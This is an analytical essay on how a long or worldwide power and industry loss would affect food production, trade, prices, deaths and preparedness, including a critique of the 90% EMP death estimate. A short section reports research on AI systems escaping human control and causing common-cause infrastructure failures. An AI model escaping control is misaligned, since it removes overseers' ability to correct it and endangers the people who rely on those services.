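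Middle Eastern fertiliser exports were still down by 70% at the end of October (Rahman, 2026, *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies*). Earlier that month, a UN official warned that parts of Asia and Africa could face a food crisis unless the United States and Iran agreed within weeks on a plan to move fertiliser through the Strait of Hormuz (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, 2026, *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis*).

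So far the effect on the world's harvest has been small. The FAO expects cereal production of 3.0 billion tonnes in 2026, 1.7% less than in 2025, according to 李 (2026), in *联合国粮农组织：11月全球食品价格指数环比下降1.3%*. The FAO lowered its maize forecast in December because of weather in the European Union and the United States. In October, EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026) reported that the FAO still expected the second-largest cereal harvest on record.

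This result is consistent with the yield model but is a weak test of it. The equation would predict that an 8% cut in nitrogen reduces yield by less than 5%, even for a wheat field that used the most nitrogen, and bad weather can easily have a larger effect. The shortage may also affect later harvests more than those of 2026, since the FAO said in December that high fertiliser and fuel costs were weighing on farmers' decisions about planting wheat.

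### From harvests to diets

The 2026 cereal harvest comes to about 1 kg a day for each of the world's 8.3 billion people. At roughly 3,500 kcal per kilogram, a 45% loss would leave:

0.55 × 3,500 = 1,925 kcal per person per day

The 1,925 kcal is a little below the 2,100 kcal that relief agencies use as a benchmark, and it does not count soybeans, potatoes, vegetables or other crops. In theory, the world could still grow nearly enough food for everyone without industry. But that figure includes all the grain that now goes to animals and fuel, as well as grain that people would have to keep for seed or would lose in storage.

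Of every 100 kcal that farmers harvest today, animals eat 36, including much of the maize and soybean, which leaves 64 for food, fuel and other uses. The table shows how many would be left if harvests of all crops fell by 30% in the first year and 45% later, about the average for the four crops in the model:

| What farm animals eat | Left in the first year | Left in later years |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount as now | 34 | 19 |
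| The same share of the harvest as now | 45 | 35 |
| Only grass, straw and other residues | 70 | 55 |

If farmers stopped giving crops to animals, people would have more crop calories in the first year than they use now, and only 14% fewer than now in later years. If farmers tried to keep all their animals fed, people would have 70% fewer than now in later years. This decision could therefore matter more than whether yields fell by 35% or 48%.

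People would still lose most of their meat, milk and eggs, and would have to eat a lot of maize and soybean in place of wheat bread and rice. Slaughtering herds early would provide extra meat for a while, but without refrigeration people would have to dry or salt whatever they could not eat quickly. They could also make up some of the loss with resilient foods, meaning those they could produce at scale after such a catastrophe.

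Stored food would delay the shortage. Moersdorf and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's food reserves typically last four to seven months. If people and animals kept eating at the normal rate, a 30% loss would use up 3.6 months of reserves in the first year. A 45% loss after that would exhaust the rest between the 13th and 20th months. Stopping animal feed at the start would make the reserves last much longer.

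These global averages assume that food can move freely. Reserves in one country would not help another that had no ships, fuel or money to get them. Many cities would also run short long before the 13th month for lack of trucks and power.

### What would happen to trade

*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much less food countries would import. It models trade as a network of countries, linked by the tonnes of each crop that one country sells to another. It uses 2022 trade data, adjusted so that grain passing through a port such as Rotterdam counts as coming from the country that grew it.

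The team then reduced each country's exports by the same percentage as its yields:

new imports = sum of (normal imports from each country × (1 − that country's yield loss))

Suppose a country buys 60% of its imported wheat from an exporter whose yields fall by half, and 40% from one whose yields fall by a fifth. It would lose 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 38% of its wheat imports. In the model, the country cannot find new suppliers.

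The team used the losses that Moersdorf and colleagues predicted for later years and found that most countries would lose 25% to 50% of their food imports. Most would lose about 20–30% of their wheat and rice imports and 20–40% of their soybean imports, though some African and European countries would lose 40–60% of their wheat imports.

Countries would keep much the same trading partners, because every major exporter would lose a substantial part of its harvest. Only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, Ireland and Iran, would move to a completely different group of wheat-trading countries. Russia would slightly overtake the United States and Canada as a wheat exporter, probably because its farmers use less fertiliser.

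A loss of imports would affect countries very differently. Jordan, which imports nearly all its wheat, would lose 29% of its supply if its imports fell by 30%. A country that imports a tenth of its wheat would lose only 3% from the same percentage fall, although its own harvest would shrink too.

Jehn and colleagues describe their estimate as a minimum, because exporters might decide to feed their own people first. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 50 and exports 50. If its yields fall by 45%, it has 55 tonnes left. In the model, it exports 27.5 tonnes and keeps 27.5. If it instead kept the 50 tonnes its people normally eat, it would export only 5, a fall of 90%. Export restrictions are common in much smaller crises. According to Arita and colleagues, countries often restricted exports of grain and vegetable oil after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and of rice in 2023.

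The trade model also leaves out the loss of transport. Moersdorf and colleagues assumed that most global trade would stop for lack of transport, in which case countries that depend on imports would lose nearly all of those imports. The trade study is also not independent support for the yield estimates, because it starts from them and Jehn worked on both.

The estimated trade losses may also be too low, because Jehn and colleagues averaged yield losses across all the grid cells in a country without giving more weight to productive ones. Productive areas generally use more fertiliser and machinery and lose more without them, so a country's total harvest would probably fall by more than this average.

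### Who could afford the food

Even if food reached the shops, many people might not be able to buy it. *Calculating equilibrium cereal prices during a multi-year productivity shock* (Hinge, Gajewski and colleagues, 2026) models how cereal production, consumption and storage would respond to several years of low yields. It finds that prices could rise more than tenfold in several scenarios. At ten times the price, a family that spends a fifth of its income on cereals would need twice its income to buy the same amount.

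High prices also help somewhat in the model, because they encourage farmers to plant more land and people to waste less. The outcome depends heavily on how fast farmers can expand their cropland, how much grain is in storage at the start, and how accurately people judge the length and severity of the crisis. Underestimating the loss does more harm than overestimating it, presumably because people who underestimate it use up their stocks too early.

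But Hinge and colleagues studied harvest failures with other causes, such as a volcanic eruption or nuclear winter. A worldwide loss of electricity would leave the weather unchanged but remove much of what markets need to work, such as bank payments, phones and freight. Farmers would also find it much harder to respond to high prices by planting more land, since they would soon be short of diesel for the land they already had.

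## How many people could die from lost infrastructure alone?

Healthy adults who have water but no food usually survive for about two months. Ten Irish republican prisoners who refused food in Northern Ireland's Maze Prison in 1981 died after 46 to 73 days, or 62 days on average. They were 23 to 29 years old, took water and salt, and had doctors nearby. Infants, older people and the sick would die sooner, as would people who had to carry water upstairs or live in an unheated flat.

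Suppose a household runs out of food five days after deliveries stop, as in the earlier example of doubled buying, and gets no more. If its healthy adults lasted as long as the prisoners, they would die between the eighth and twelfth weeks after deliveries stopped. That is roughly the soonest that hunger alone could kill large numbers of healthy adults.

People who get some food survive much longer than people who get none. In 1944–45, the physiologist Ancel Keys at the University of Minnesota fed 36 male volunteers about 1,570 kcal a day, a little under half of what they had eaten before, for 24 weeks. They lost about a quarter of their weight and became weak, cold, depressed and obsessed with food. None of them died, but they had clean water, a heated building and medical care, which many people in a long blackout would lack.

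How long body fat lasts helps to explain the difference. A kilogram of body fat stores about 7,700 kcal. A person who needs 2,100 kcal a day and eats nothing would burn 10 kg of fat in about 37 days. If they ate 1,260 kcal a day, the same fat would last about 92 days. Starving bodies burn less energy, so the fat would last longer in both cases, but they lose muscle as well as fat.

### The Dutch Hunger Winter

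The western Netherlands in 1944–45 is probably the closest historical case of a modern urban region losing food transport and fuel together. In September 1944, the Dutch government in exile called a railway strike to hinder the German army. The occupiers retaliated by banning food shipments to the west, which includes Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague. They eased the ban on shipments by boat in November, but fuel was scarce and ice soon closed the canals. The front line also cut the cities off from the coal mines in the south, so gas and electricity supplies failed.

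| Date | Official adult ration in the western cities, per day |
|---|---|
| December 1943 | About 1,800 kcal |
| October 1944 | About 1,400 kcal |
| Late November 1944 | Under 1,000 kcal |
| December 1944–April 1945 | 400–800 kcal |
| June 1945 | Over 2,000 kcal |

Most people ate somewhat more than the ration. They bought food on the black market, queued at soup kitchens, ate sugar beet and tulip bulbs, and walked or cycled to farms to trade linen and jewellery for potatoes.

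According to most estimates, the famine killed about 20,000 of the region's roughly 4.5 million people, or about 0.4%. Deaths were highest in the first three months of 1945, four to six months after the strike began. Infants and elderly people, especially men, were at the greatest risk.

Spread over five months, 20,000 deaths come to about 0.3 per 10,000 people a day above normal mortality. The region as a whole therefore stayed well below the modern threshold for Famine, although the worst-hit cities had much higher death rates than the countryside.

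The German occupation made the Dutch case worse in some ways than a loss of infrastructure alone would have been. German forces seized trains, trucks, bicycles and food, and many men stayed indoors to avoid forced labour. People had already been living on rations for years. But farms were within a long bicycle ride of the cities, most homes could burn wood, and ration offices kept working. Swedish flour arrived early in 1945, and Allied aircraft dropped food from late April. A country that lost its power for a year might have none of these advantages.

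### Where the 90% figure came from

A far higher estimate in circulation is that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year of an electromagnetic pulse that destroyed the grid. Its clearest origin is a hearing on 10 July 2008, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009).

Roscoe Bartlett, a Maryland congressman, had introduced the legislation that created the EMP Commission, a panel of experts who advised Congress on the threat. At the hearing, he described an unpublished novel, *One Second After*, in which a pulse shuts down the whole country. A year later in the novel, 90% of Americans are dead. In the hills of North Carolina 80% have died, and in New York City only 25,000 people are alive.

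Bartlett asked the commission's chair, William Graham, whether this was realistic. Graham replied that it was "in the correct range". He acknowledged that nobody had experience of a country of 300 million people losing its infrastructure, and that most Americans did not produce their own food. He reasoned that about 30 million people, or 10%, could survive in "a basically rural economy". He also agreed that the average city had about three days of food.

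The idea is older than the novel. In *Electromagnetic Pulse*, a speech to the House, Bartlett (2005) recalled a conversation with the physicist Lowell Wood, who later served on the commission. Wood had compared a pulse to a "giant continental time machine" that would take the country's technology back a century. When Bartlett objected that such technology could not support 285 million people, Wood agreed and said the population would shrink to a size the technology could support.

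The figure then spread without Graham's caveats. Pry (2014), in *Electromagnetic Pulse*, told a House subcommittee that either a nuclear attack or a severe solar storm could kill nine in ten Americans. Woolsey (2015), in *Heading Toward An EMP Catastrophe*, attributed the 90% figure to the commission itself. According to SOFREP's *Experts Warn Congress a North Korean EMP Could Kill Millions*, Graham and Pry repeated the figure to Congress in 2017 as the share of Americans who could die within a year.

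The EMP Commission's own report that July, *Assessing the Threat from Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (2017), was vaguer. In a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *EMP Commission warns ‘blackout’ of electricity, food, water*, the commission wrote that "a large fraction" of Americans could die, but gave no percentage. It noted that the country had fewer than 60 million people in the 1800s, many of whom had skills and equipment that people now lack.

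Nobody seems to have published a calculation behind the 90% figure. The review *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019) found no model and could not trace a primary source. It also says that the commission's chair, Graham, gave no estimate of deaths in his testimony, but this overlooks his spoken answer in 2008.

### Does the reasoning hold up?

All these versions assume that the population would fall to what an older economy supported. The result depends heavily on which older economy they choose:

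| Comparison | Population | Implied deaths among 340 million Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Graham's rural economy | 30 million | 91% |
| The 1800s, in the commission's report | Under 60 million | Over 82% |
| 1922, before most farms had electricity | 110 million | 68% |

*Millions of Americans Could Die*, in The National Interest, makes the comparison with 1922 and argues that two-thirds or more of Americans could die. Wood's time machine comparison also implies a death toll below 90%. The United States had about 84 million people in 1905, a century before Bartlett's speech, so a fall to that level would mean the deaths of about 70% of the 285 million.

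The larger problem is that a past population was not necessarily the most that the land could feed. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, close to Graham's figure. But its population had grown by about a third in ten years and the country was exporting food, so its farmers had not reached a limit.

Total calories don't support the 90% figure either. Even if a typical American maize crop shrank by 48%, the long-run yield loss that the yield model predicts for North America, it would still contain more than twice the calories that 340 million people need. But farmers would need seed, working animals and a great many people to grow and harvest it.

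Graham's point about people who don't grow their own food is stronger. About 80% of Americans live in urban areas. If no trucks ran for a year, no food came from abroad and nobody left the cities, most city residents would starve however large the harvest was. But all three conditions would have to last for months. Hungry Dutch families left the cities to look for food, and other countries would still have ships and grain after an attack on the United States alone.

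The number of deaths also depends on how much the pulse damages. The review reports that every industrial control system the commission exposed to a simulated pulse failed, which supports the fear of a long outage. But cars suffered only minor damage, even in a strong field, although Bartlett had imagined a country where almost everyone had to walk and Graham had said that the test data supported this. If trucks fared as well as cars, the main obstacle to moving food would be a lack of fuel, which is easier to fix than millions of ruined engines.

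The review describes three studies with "incompatible" results on what the slow part of a pulse would do to the grid. One from 1991 found little damage, one from 2010 predicted the collapse of the entire grid, and one from 2017 predicted the loss of a few scattered transformers. Claims about repair times can also rest on very little evidence. Woolsey told the Senate that the National Academy of Sciences expected recovery from a great solar storm to take 4–10 years, if it was possible at all. The review traces that estimate to a single presentation at an academy workshop by Kappenman, whose forecasts of transformer damage other experts dispute.

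The 90% figure is therefore a guess about a worst case in which nearly everything stays broken and nobody sends help. It isn't impossible, but it shouldn't be treated as a forecast.

### How sharing changes the toll

The same amount of food can lead to very different numbers of deaths. Suppose a country has 60% of the food it needs, and each person needs 2,100 kcal a day. Equal sharing would give everyone:

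0.6 × 2,100 = 1,260 kcal a day

If some people eat a full diet, the others get less:

| People who eat 2,100 kcal | What everyone else eats |
|---|---|
| None | 1,260 kcal |
| 20% | 1,050 kcal |
| 50% | 420 kcal |
| 60% | Nothing |

The last row shows the most unequal outcome possible if nobody takes more than they need. In the United States, 136 million people would have no food. Judging by the hunger strikers, most of them would die within about 11 weeks of their last meal.

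If food were shared equally, most healthy adults could probably survive for six months or more. A diet of 1,260 kcal a day is 60% of what the average person in this example needs, whereas the Minnesota volunteers lived on less than half of their earlier diet. Many people would still die, particularly young children, pregnant women and people who were already ill, and infections would spread more easily.

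In the third row, half the population would have about 420 kcal each, near the bottom of the Dutch range. But the Dutch could often add to their rations, and the very low rations lasted only about five months.

If people with access to food ate or wasted 3,500 kcal each a day, about what the American food supply now provides per person, the same total would feed only 36% of the population. In the American HEMP model, consumption drops below 50% of need if recovery is slow. If supply fell to 50% of need, the most unequal sharing would leave half the population with nothing.

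A country without trucks could drift towards the outcome in the last row even if every town shared its food fairly among its own residents.

### What could kill people before hunger does

Many people would die long before the eighth week for lack of safe water or medical care. About 550,000 Americans depend on dialysis, and patients who stop usually die within a week or two. Around two million have type 1 diabetes and cannot live long without insulin. Together, the two groups make up about 0.75% of the population, a larger share than died in the Dutch famine. Many people with diabetes would have several weeks of insulin at home, which would give relief workers some time to reach them.

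Even short blackouts kill people. Graham used the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States as an example of a fairly harmless failure, because it damaged no equipment and power returned within two days. But Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated in *Lights Out* that it caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. No one could have starved in that time, and studies of Puerto Rico did not attribute its 2,975 excess deaths to hunger either.

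Hunger and disease would also reinforce each other in a longer outage. Malnourished people recover less well from infections, and children with diarrhoea absorb less of what they eat. Hunger might therefore contribute to a death from dirty water in the third month, and researchers would struggle to separate the two causes.

Violence is the hardest part of the death toll to estimate. Denkenberger and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which city dwellers cannot find food or water, and unrest and mass migration break society into smaller and smaller groups. The deadly riots in Venezuela in 2019 happened during a blackout of about a week, so they are little guide to what would happen in the third month of a longer one. Migration could also save lives by bringing people closer to food, if the towns they reached had clean water and shelter for them.

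Pry named starvation, disease and societal collapse as the causes of the 90% but did not say how many deaths each would cause. That makes the claim difficult to test. The estimates also come from very different kinds of evidence:

| Event | Deaths | Share of population | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, August 2003 | About 90 | 0.001% | Comparison with normal mortality |
| Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria | 2,975 | 0.09% | Comparison with expected mortality |
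| Western Netherlands, 1944–45 | About 20,000 | 0.4% | Historical estimates |
| Grid-destroying pulse, United States | Over 200 million | Two-thirds or more | Population of 1922 |
| Grid-destroying pulse, United States | Up to about 300 million | Up to 90% | Guess about a rural economy |

The estimates from real events are all below 1%, while those above 50% rest on comparisons with the past. None of the real events was nearly as severe as a year-long national blackout, so they don't show that its toll would be below 1%. Tens of millions of people could die if cities went without food for months. There is no good basis for a more precise figure.

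### Could the loss threaten civilisation?

Other countries could help the United States recover from a national loss of electricity, but after a worldwide loss there would be no unaffected country to help. Woolsey warned that a repeat of the 1859 Carrington solar storm could put billions of lives at risk. Denkenberger and colleagues think a global loss of industry is unlikely to cause human extinction directly. They estimate that even pre-industrial yields of about 1.3 tonnes of dry crop per hectare could feed everyone, if the food could reach them.

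Their main concern is that civilisation might not recover. Factories and cities could disappear, along with most cooperation beyond the extended family. Survivors would have fewer easily reached fossil fuels and ores than earlier societies did, although they could recover metals from landfills. The climate might be less stable than it has been for the last 10,000 years, and people might lose much of today's technical knowledge. If recovery took long enough, a supervolcano or an asteroid could kill the remaining survivors.

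Denkenberger and colleagues polled the audience at a 2018 conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good. On average, respondents thought that a global loss of industry would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 16%. One of the researchers separately estimated 7%. Both figures combine the chance that humanity never recovers with the chance that it recovers to a worse future.

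The team also gave average estimates of 0.3% and 0.09% for the yearly probability of such a loss. Simply multiplying the averages gives the expected loss per year:

0.3% × 16% = about 0.05%

0.09% × 7% = about 0.006%

The first result is nearly eight times the second, and both are based on opinion. Half the poll's respondents chose the very broad range of 10% to 100%. The researchers recorded those answers as 30%, so they account for about 15 of the 16 percentage points in the poll's average. If the same people had meant 15%, the average would have been about 8.5%, close to the researcher's own estimate.

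### Would the failures keep spreading?

AI is a possible cause of infrastructure loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines several ways this could happen, including deliberate misuse, careless deployment and systems that escape human control. Many utilities might also rely on the same automated software, so one flaw could make them all fail at once. Such a common-cause failure can do great damage even if no failure spreads from one service to another.

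Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a severe disruption does not automatically become a global catastrophe, because backup equipment, other suppliers, emergency services and skilled engineers can contain it. Anyone predicting a catastrophe therefore has to explain how the failure would spread and why each of these safeguards would fail. A prediction of extinction needs a further argument, because people live in many places and circumstances, and some could adapt. The two researchers don't estimate how likely any of this is.

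The opposing argument is that the barriers depend on the services that have failed. The EMP Commission's 2004 report, quoted in The National Interest, warned that outages could become "mutually reinforcing" until they irreversibly damaged the country's ability to support its people. In the pandemic scenario from Denkenberger and colleagues, for example, the blackout keeps engineers from getting the parts they need to end it.

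A simple formula shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose each failure causes, on average, *r* further failures. If *r* is less than 1, the total is:

total failures = initial failures ÷ (1 − *r*)

If each failure causes an average of 0.5 more (*r* = 0.5), ten initial failures become 20 in total. If *r* is 0.9, they become 100. If it is 1 or more, the failures keep spreading until nothing is left to fail or someone stops them. Good backups lower *r*, while shared dependence on one power grid or phone network raises it. Real infrastructure is less regular, and *r* would change as batteries ran down or repair crews arrived.

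Experience so far favours Sienicki and Sienicki. Operators restored the Iberian grid within a day, and Cuban engineers restarted theirs after each collapse in 2026 despite a continuing fuel shortage. But both places had some outside help, which a worldwide loss would remove, so they are much weaker evidence about whether such a loss would stop spreading.

The two positions also overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that safeguards that look separate can fail together if they rely on the same communications or institutions, and Denkenberger and colleagues don't claim that collapse is certain. They disagree more about who bears the burden of proof, and whether an unlikely but irreversible loss justifies preparing before anyone has shown exactly how it would happen.

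The world might also shut down its own electricity to stop an AI system that had escaped control, as Denkenberger and colleagues mention. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that switching off one machine may not stop a process that runs on many, and that shutting down a system can be dangerous if essential services depend on it. A deliberate power cut would at least leave transformers and power stations intact, and a government that had time to plan could move food and fuel into the cities first.

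## Which measures would keep people fed in the first weeks?

In the first weeks of an outage, a country would still have a good deal of food, but much of it would be in the wrong place, need milling or cooking, or be in shops that couldn't take payment. Measures that help people reach, buy or cook this food can keep them fed for as many extra days as adding a new stockpile.

| Measure | What it adds | Main cost | Who may miss out | What failure it helps with |
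|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and water at home | 3–10 days for each household that follows the advice | Shopping and storage space | Poor families, people in small flats | Almost any |
| National grain reserve | From about a week to several months | Storage and replacing old stock | Places without mills or trucks | Lost imports, bad harvests |
| Backup power and priority fuel | Access to food already in warehouses | Generators, tanks and upkeep | Small shops, remote places | Lost power or fuel |
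| Cash and offline payment | Access to food already in shops | Some unpaid bills | People with no money | Lost phone or bank networks |
| Rationing | About 40% more time if everyone eats 70% of normal | Staff, enforcement and hunger | People missing from the lists | Any shortage |
| Public kitchens | A way to eat food that needs cooking | Fuel, water and staff | Housebound people | No power, gas or water at home |

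### Food and water at home

Since March 2025, the European Commission has recommended that households be able to support themselves for 72 hours. Its strategy drew partly on German and Nordic plans, according to The Irish Times' *Stockpile 72 hours of supplies in case of disaster or attack* (2025). The Commission presented a new guide for households on 3 November 2026, according to iefimerida's *Νέος οδηγός επιβίωσης 72 ωρών από την Κομισιόν για τους πολίτες* (2026). Finland also advises three days. Sweden and Switzerland advise about a week, and Germany suggests ten days but says three would help.

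Three days is enough for most grid collapses that do little damage, but not for a major storm or a long fuel cut-off.

Most people in the EU do not keep the emergency stocks they are advised to keep. In a 2024 survey described in PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk awareness and preparedness of the EU population*, 29% of EU citizens stockpiled food and drink and 20% kept emergency water. Verian's *Almost six in ten Europeans feel they are not well prepared* reports that 65% of Slovenians felt well prepared, compared with 25% of Maltese. Finns and Swedes were also near the top, but people who feel prepared may not have stored food.

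The share of people with enough food is probably higher than 29%, because many have full cupboards that they don't think of as a stockpile. In the 2025 British survey, two-thirds of respondents said they had three days of ready-to-eat food. Yet the National Audit Office reports that 51% called their household slightly prepared or not prepared at all.

Households may be shorter of water than of food. Three days' supply for a family of four weighs about 36 kg and takes up a lot of room in a small flat.

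The food need not cost much. A tin of baked beans contains about 330 kcal, so three days at 2,100 kcal a day would take 19 tins per person, or about £10 at 50p a tin. Oats would be cheaper and much lighter, and can be eaten after soaking in cold water.

But £10 a head is a lot for a family that can't afford this week's shopping. McRae (2026) reports in *How can you buy food to prepare for a crisis* that many British food banks say they are at breaking point and struggle to provide food from week to week. They could hardly build up an emergency stock as well. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, supports the 72-hour target but stresses that preparedness varies with people's circumstances (*European Preparedness Union Strategy*).

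A government could give poor households emergency food packs. Providing £10 of food each for five million people would cost £50 million before delivery. During the pandemic, the British government spent £200 million on 4.7 million food boxes for clinically vulnerable people, or about £43 a box. However, a hungry family would sensibly eat its pack long before any emergency. A stock at a nearby school or community centre might help them more, if someone could open the building and hand out the food.

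Britain began its three-year "Be Ready" campaign on 22 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026) says the campaign's advice to prepare for three days of disruption matches that of France, Ireland and the Netherlands. The Cabinet Office consulted people who use food banks, among others, through charities. Some of the recommended steps are free, such as joining a register that tells utilities which customers may need extra help.

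Shoppers responded to the UK's stockpile warning within days. *Beans, water and radios sell out after UK’s stockpile warning* (Carey, 2026) reported on the rush on 27 October. *UK Shoppers Buy More Emergency Supplies After Readiness Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that bottled water sales over the campaign's first ten days were 67% higher than a year earlier. About 400,000 more people a day than usual bought tinned meat, an increase of 43%.

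The typical pack of tinned meat stayed at around 500 grams, roughly half a day's food for one person. This looks more like many people buying a little extra than a few people hoarding. Gaps on the shelves widened for water and milk, but the trucks were running and could refill them. During a blackout, the same purchases would leave less food for the next shoppers. The sales figures don't show whether poorer households bought extra, or whether people will replace what they eat.

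### National reserves

The Swiss government decides which goods the country must stock and how much of each, but private businesses own the stocks (Federal Office for National Economic Supply, *Strategic stockpiling*). Grain mills hold much of the wheat, so it is already where it can be ground into flour. The reserves also include rice, sugar, cooking oil, fertiliser, rapeseed for planting and ingredients for making yeast.

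SwissCommunity's *Switzerland's emergency stocks* describes these reserves as enough for the population's needs for three to four months, based on 2,300 kcal per person a day. It also gives their size as tens of thousands of tonnes. Feeding nine million people entirely from storage for 90 days would take far more:

9 million × 2,300 kcal × 90 days ÷ 3,500 kcal per kg = about 530,000 tonnes of grain

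The tonnage may refer to each product separately. Even so, "three to four months" probably means how long each staple would last at its normal rate of use, alongside other food, rather than as a complete diet. The same may be true of Finland's nine months of grain. If grain normally provided a third of people's calories, a nine-month supply would last three months as their only food.

| Country | Size of reserve | Who holds it | Recent status |
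|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 3–4 months of staples | Private firms, by law | Released some animal feed from September 2026 |
| Finland | About 9 months of grain | The state, in private stores | In place in 2026 |
| Norway | 30,000 tonnes of grain | Private firms, under contract | Rebuilding began with 2024–25 contracts |
| Sweden | Not published in tonnes or months | The state | Rebuilding had begun by 2026 |
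| Britain | None | Nobody | No plans as of April 2026 |

Finland pays for its reserve with a small share of its tax on energy use. Private firms compete every four years for contracts to store the grain.

Norway ended its grain stocks in 2005 but later decided to rebuild them. According to Swissinfo, it contracted for 30,000 tonnes for 2024 and 2025, at 63 million kroner a year. That is 5.4 kg for each of its 5.6 million people, which would make about 4 kg of white flour, enough to live on for about a week. The reserve costs only around 11 kroner per person a year.

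The Swiss government released part of its reserve of protein-rich animal feed in 2026, after low water on the Rhine and Danube had held up imports. It allowed firms to withdraw up to 20% of the stock, or some 16,000 tonnes, between September and the end of February 2027 (Swissinfo's *Swiss farmers draw on fodder reserves*). Such reserves are meant for shortages like this one, in which barges could not bring enough feed but Switzerland still had electricity and trucks.

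Reserves can also be smaller than official targets require. Swiss aviation fuel reserves had fallen to 72 days' supply, below the required 90, during the oil shortage that followed the Iran war, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss aviation fuel reserves below mandatory levels*. Aviation fuel has little to do with food, but a food reserve could also fall short just when a country needed it.

A blackout would make grain much harder to use. A city of one million people would need 400 tonnes of flour a day to give each person 400 grams, about two-thirds of their calories. At the rate used earlier, milling each day's flour would take about 54,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Generators would burn about 14,500 litres of diesel to produce that, or half a tanker load. About 15 large trucks could carry the flour.

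These are modest amounts for a whole city. It is harder to have large enough generators at the mills beforehand and to get staff to work. Sweden is considering mobile mills for this reason, but bakeries would still need power and water, or families would need a way to make flatbread at home. In the first two weeks, rice or tinned food in a nearby warehouse would probably feed more people than a much larger stock of wheat.

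### Power and fuel for the food chain

A generator at a filling station would be among the cheapest improvements. If the pumps and controls use 10 kilowatts for 12 hours a day, they need:

10 kW × 12 hours × 0.27 litres = about 32 litres of diesel a day

That is less than 0.1% of what a full British station holds. Since 2006, Florida has required new filling stations to have wiring that accepts a portable generator. Not every station needs a generator, as long as enough stations on the routes that food and fuel trucks use have one.

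Food warehouses need to store more fuel. The example warehouse from earlier burned 3,240 litres of diesel a day, so a two-week supply would be about 45,000 litres. Supplying all 131 British supermarket distribution centres would take nearly six million litres, or roughly £9 million at £1.50 a litre. Tanks, generators and upkeep would add to the cost, and firms would have to use and replace the diesel before it deteriorated. Most German food warehouses have fuel for two days, and with this reserve the British centres could keep working much longer.

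Sweden is testing state-owned mobile generators for critical parts of its food supply. These suit regional blackouts, because crews can move them to where the power has failed. In a national blackout, every site would need a generator at once, so 20 mobile units could serve only 20 sites. Waterworks should probably get generators first, because people can go much longer without food than without water.

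Fuel also has to reach the businesses that supply food. Several British food businesses told the National Audit Office that they did not know whether they would have priority in a shortage of diesel or electricity. The energy ministry has agreed that its fuel priority list should include critical parts of the food supply, but was still working out the details with the food ministry in 2026. Until late 2025, the food ministry had not considered any single food site critical enough for the government's map of essential infrastructure. It is now adding sites, beginning with supermarket distribution centres.

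Finland has a register of about 1,500 critical companies in several sectors, including food. The companies report on their situation every month, and the government sends them all a combined report. Officials and managers who already know each other would lose less time in a crisis, especially if most phones had stopped working.

In 2023, Britain rehearsed a national power outage in an exercise called Mighty Oak. It showed that many government plans were not good enough to maintain food, water and other essential services. Departments worked separately and gave little thought to how much they depended on each other. The exercise led to a recommendation for detailed national plans that start automatically, which would be very important if ministers couldn't reach the people carrying them out.

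The food ministry considered a full plan to distribute food to vulnerable people, but decided in 2024 that the cost was out of proportion to the risk. The National Audit Office points out that the ministry had not first worked out how much risk it was willing to accept. The ministry is now preparing a more basic plan, which may include help with feeding babies under six months. Babies who depend on formula need safe water as well as the powder, and they cannot go on half rations.

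Food companies had little part in these preparations. The ministry has taken part in seven food-related exercises since 2023, and only one included food companies. Several companies had never seen the plans they would be expected to help carry out.

### Paying, rationing and cooking

Shops could keep serving people who have no cash by taking card payments offline. The terminal stores each transaction and sends it to the bank later. It still needs power, and the shop or bank has to accept that some customers won't have enough money in their accounts. If 3% of payments failed, the average loss on a £50 purchase would be £1.50. A government could cover these losses for a week or two so that shops kept accepting cards.

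In 2025, Sweden's central bank set a target of making offline card payments possible for food, fuel and medicine by July 2026. The Dutch central bank advises people to keep €70 in cash for each adult and €30 for each child. Either measure would have helped in the Iberian blackout, when millions of people could not pay by card. People with empty accounts would still need vouchers or free food.

Rationing can gain several days without adding any food. If a city has 4.5 days of food in its shops and three days in its homes, and everyone eats 70% of a normal diet, the 7.5 days become:

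7.5 ÷ 0.7 = 10.7 days

Some families would have nothing in their cupboards, even if the average household had food. A ration sold in shops would help them only if they could pay, and staff would need a way to stop people from collecting it twice. Without a network, that probably means a paper card and one assigned shop for each household. Even a fair system doesn't help much if there is too little food to share. Cuba already assigns households to ration shops, but its ration in 2026 covered less than six days a month.

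British ministers could introduce rationing through emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but have never tested this. The food ministry concluded in 2025 that its powers were too weak for a catastrophe, partly because it cannot order businesses to act. Norway can require businesses to take part in an emergency response, and pays for what it orders, such as larger food stocks. Sometimes removing an obstacle is enough, as when the British government relaxed competition law during the pandemic so that supermarkets could coordinate.

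Public kitchens would be most useful where people have rice or flour but no way to cook it. One large pot takes much less fuel and water than hundreds of small ones, and the cooks can serve people who have no money. In 1943, Britain's roughly 2,000 public canteens, known as British Restaurants, served about 600,000 meals a day. At about 300 meals a day per canteen, a city of one million would need almost 700 canteens to give a fifth of its people one meal a day. Large school and hospital kitchens could each serve many more meals, so a city that used them might need far fewer kitchens.

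Someone would have to take meals to people who can't leave home. England's 38 local resilience forums, which bring together councils and emergency services, might organise this, but most do not plan specifically for a loss of food supply. They also might not be able to identify everyone who needed help. The utilities' register of vulnerable customers would be a useful start if the forums had a copy on paper.

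### The debate over "Just in Case"

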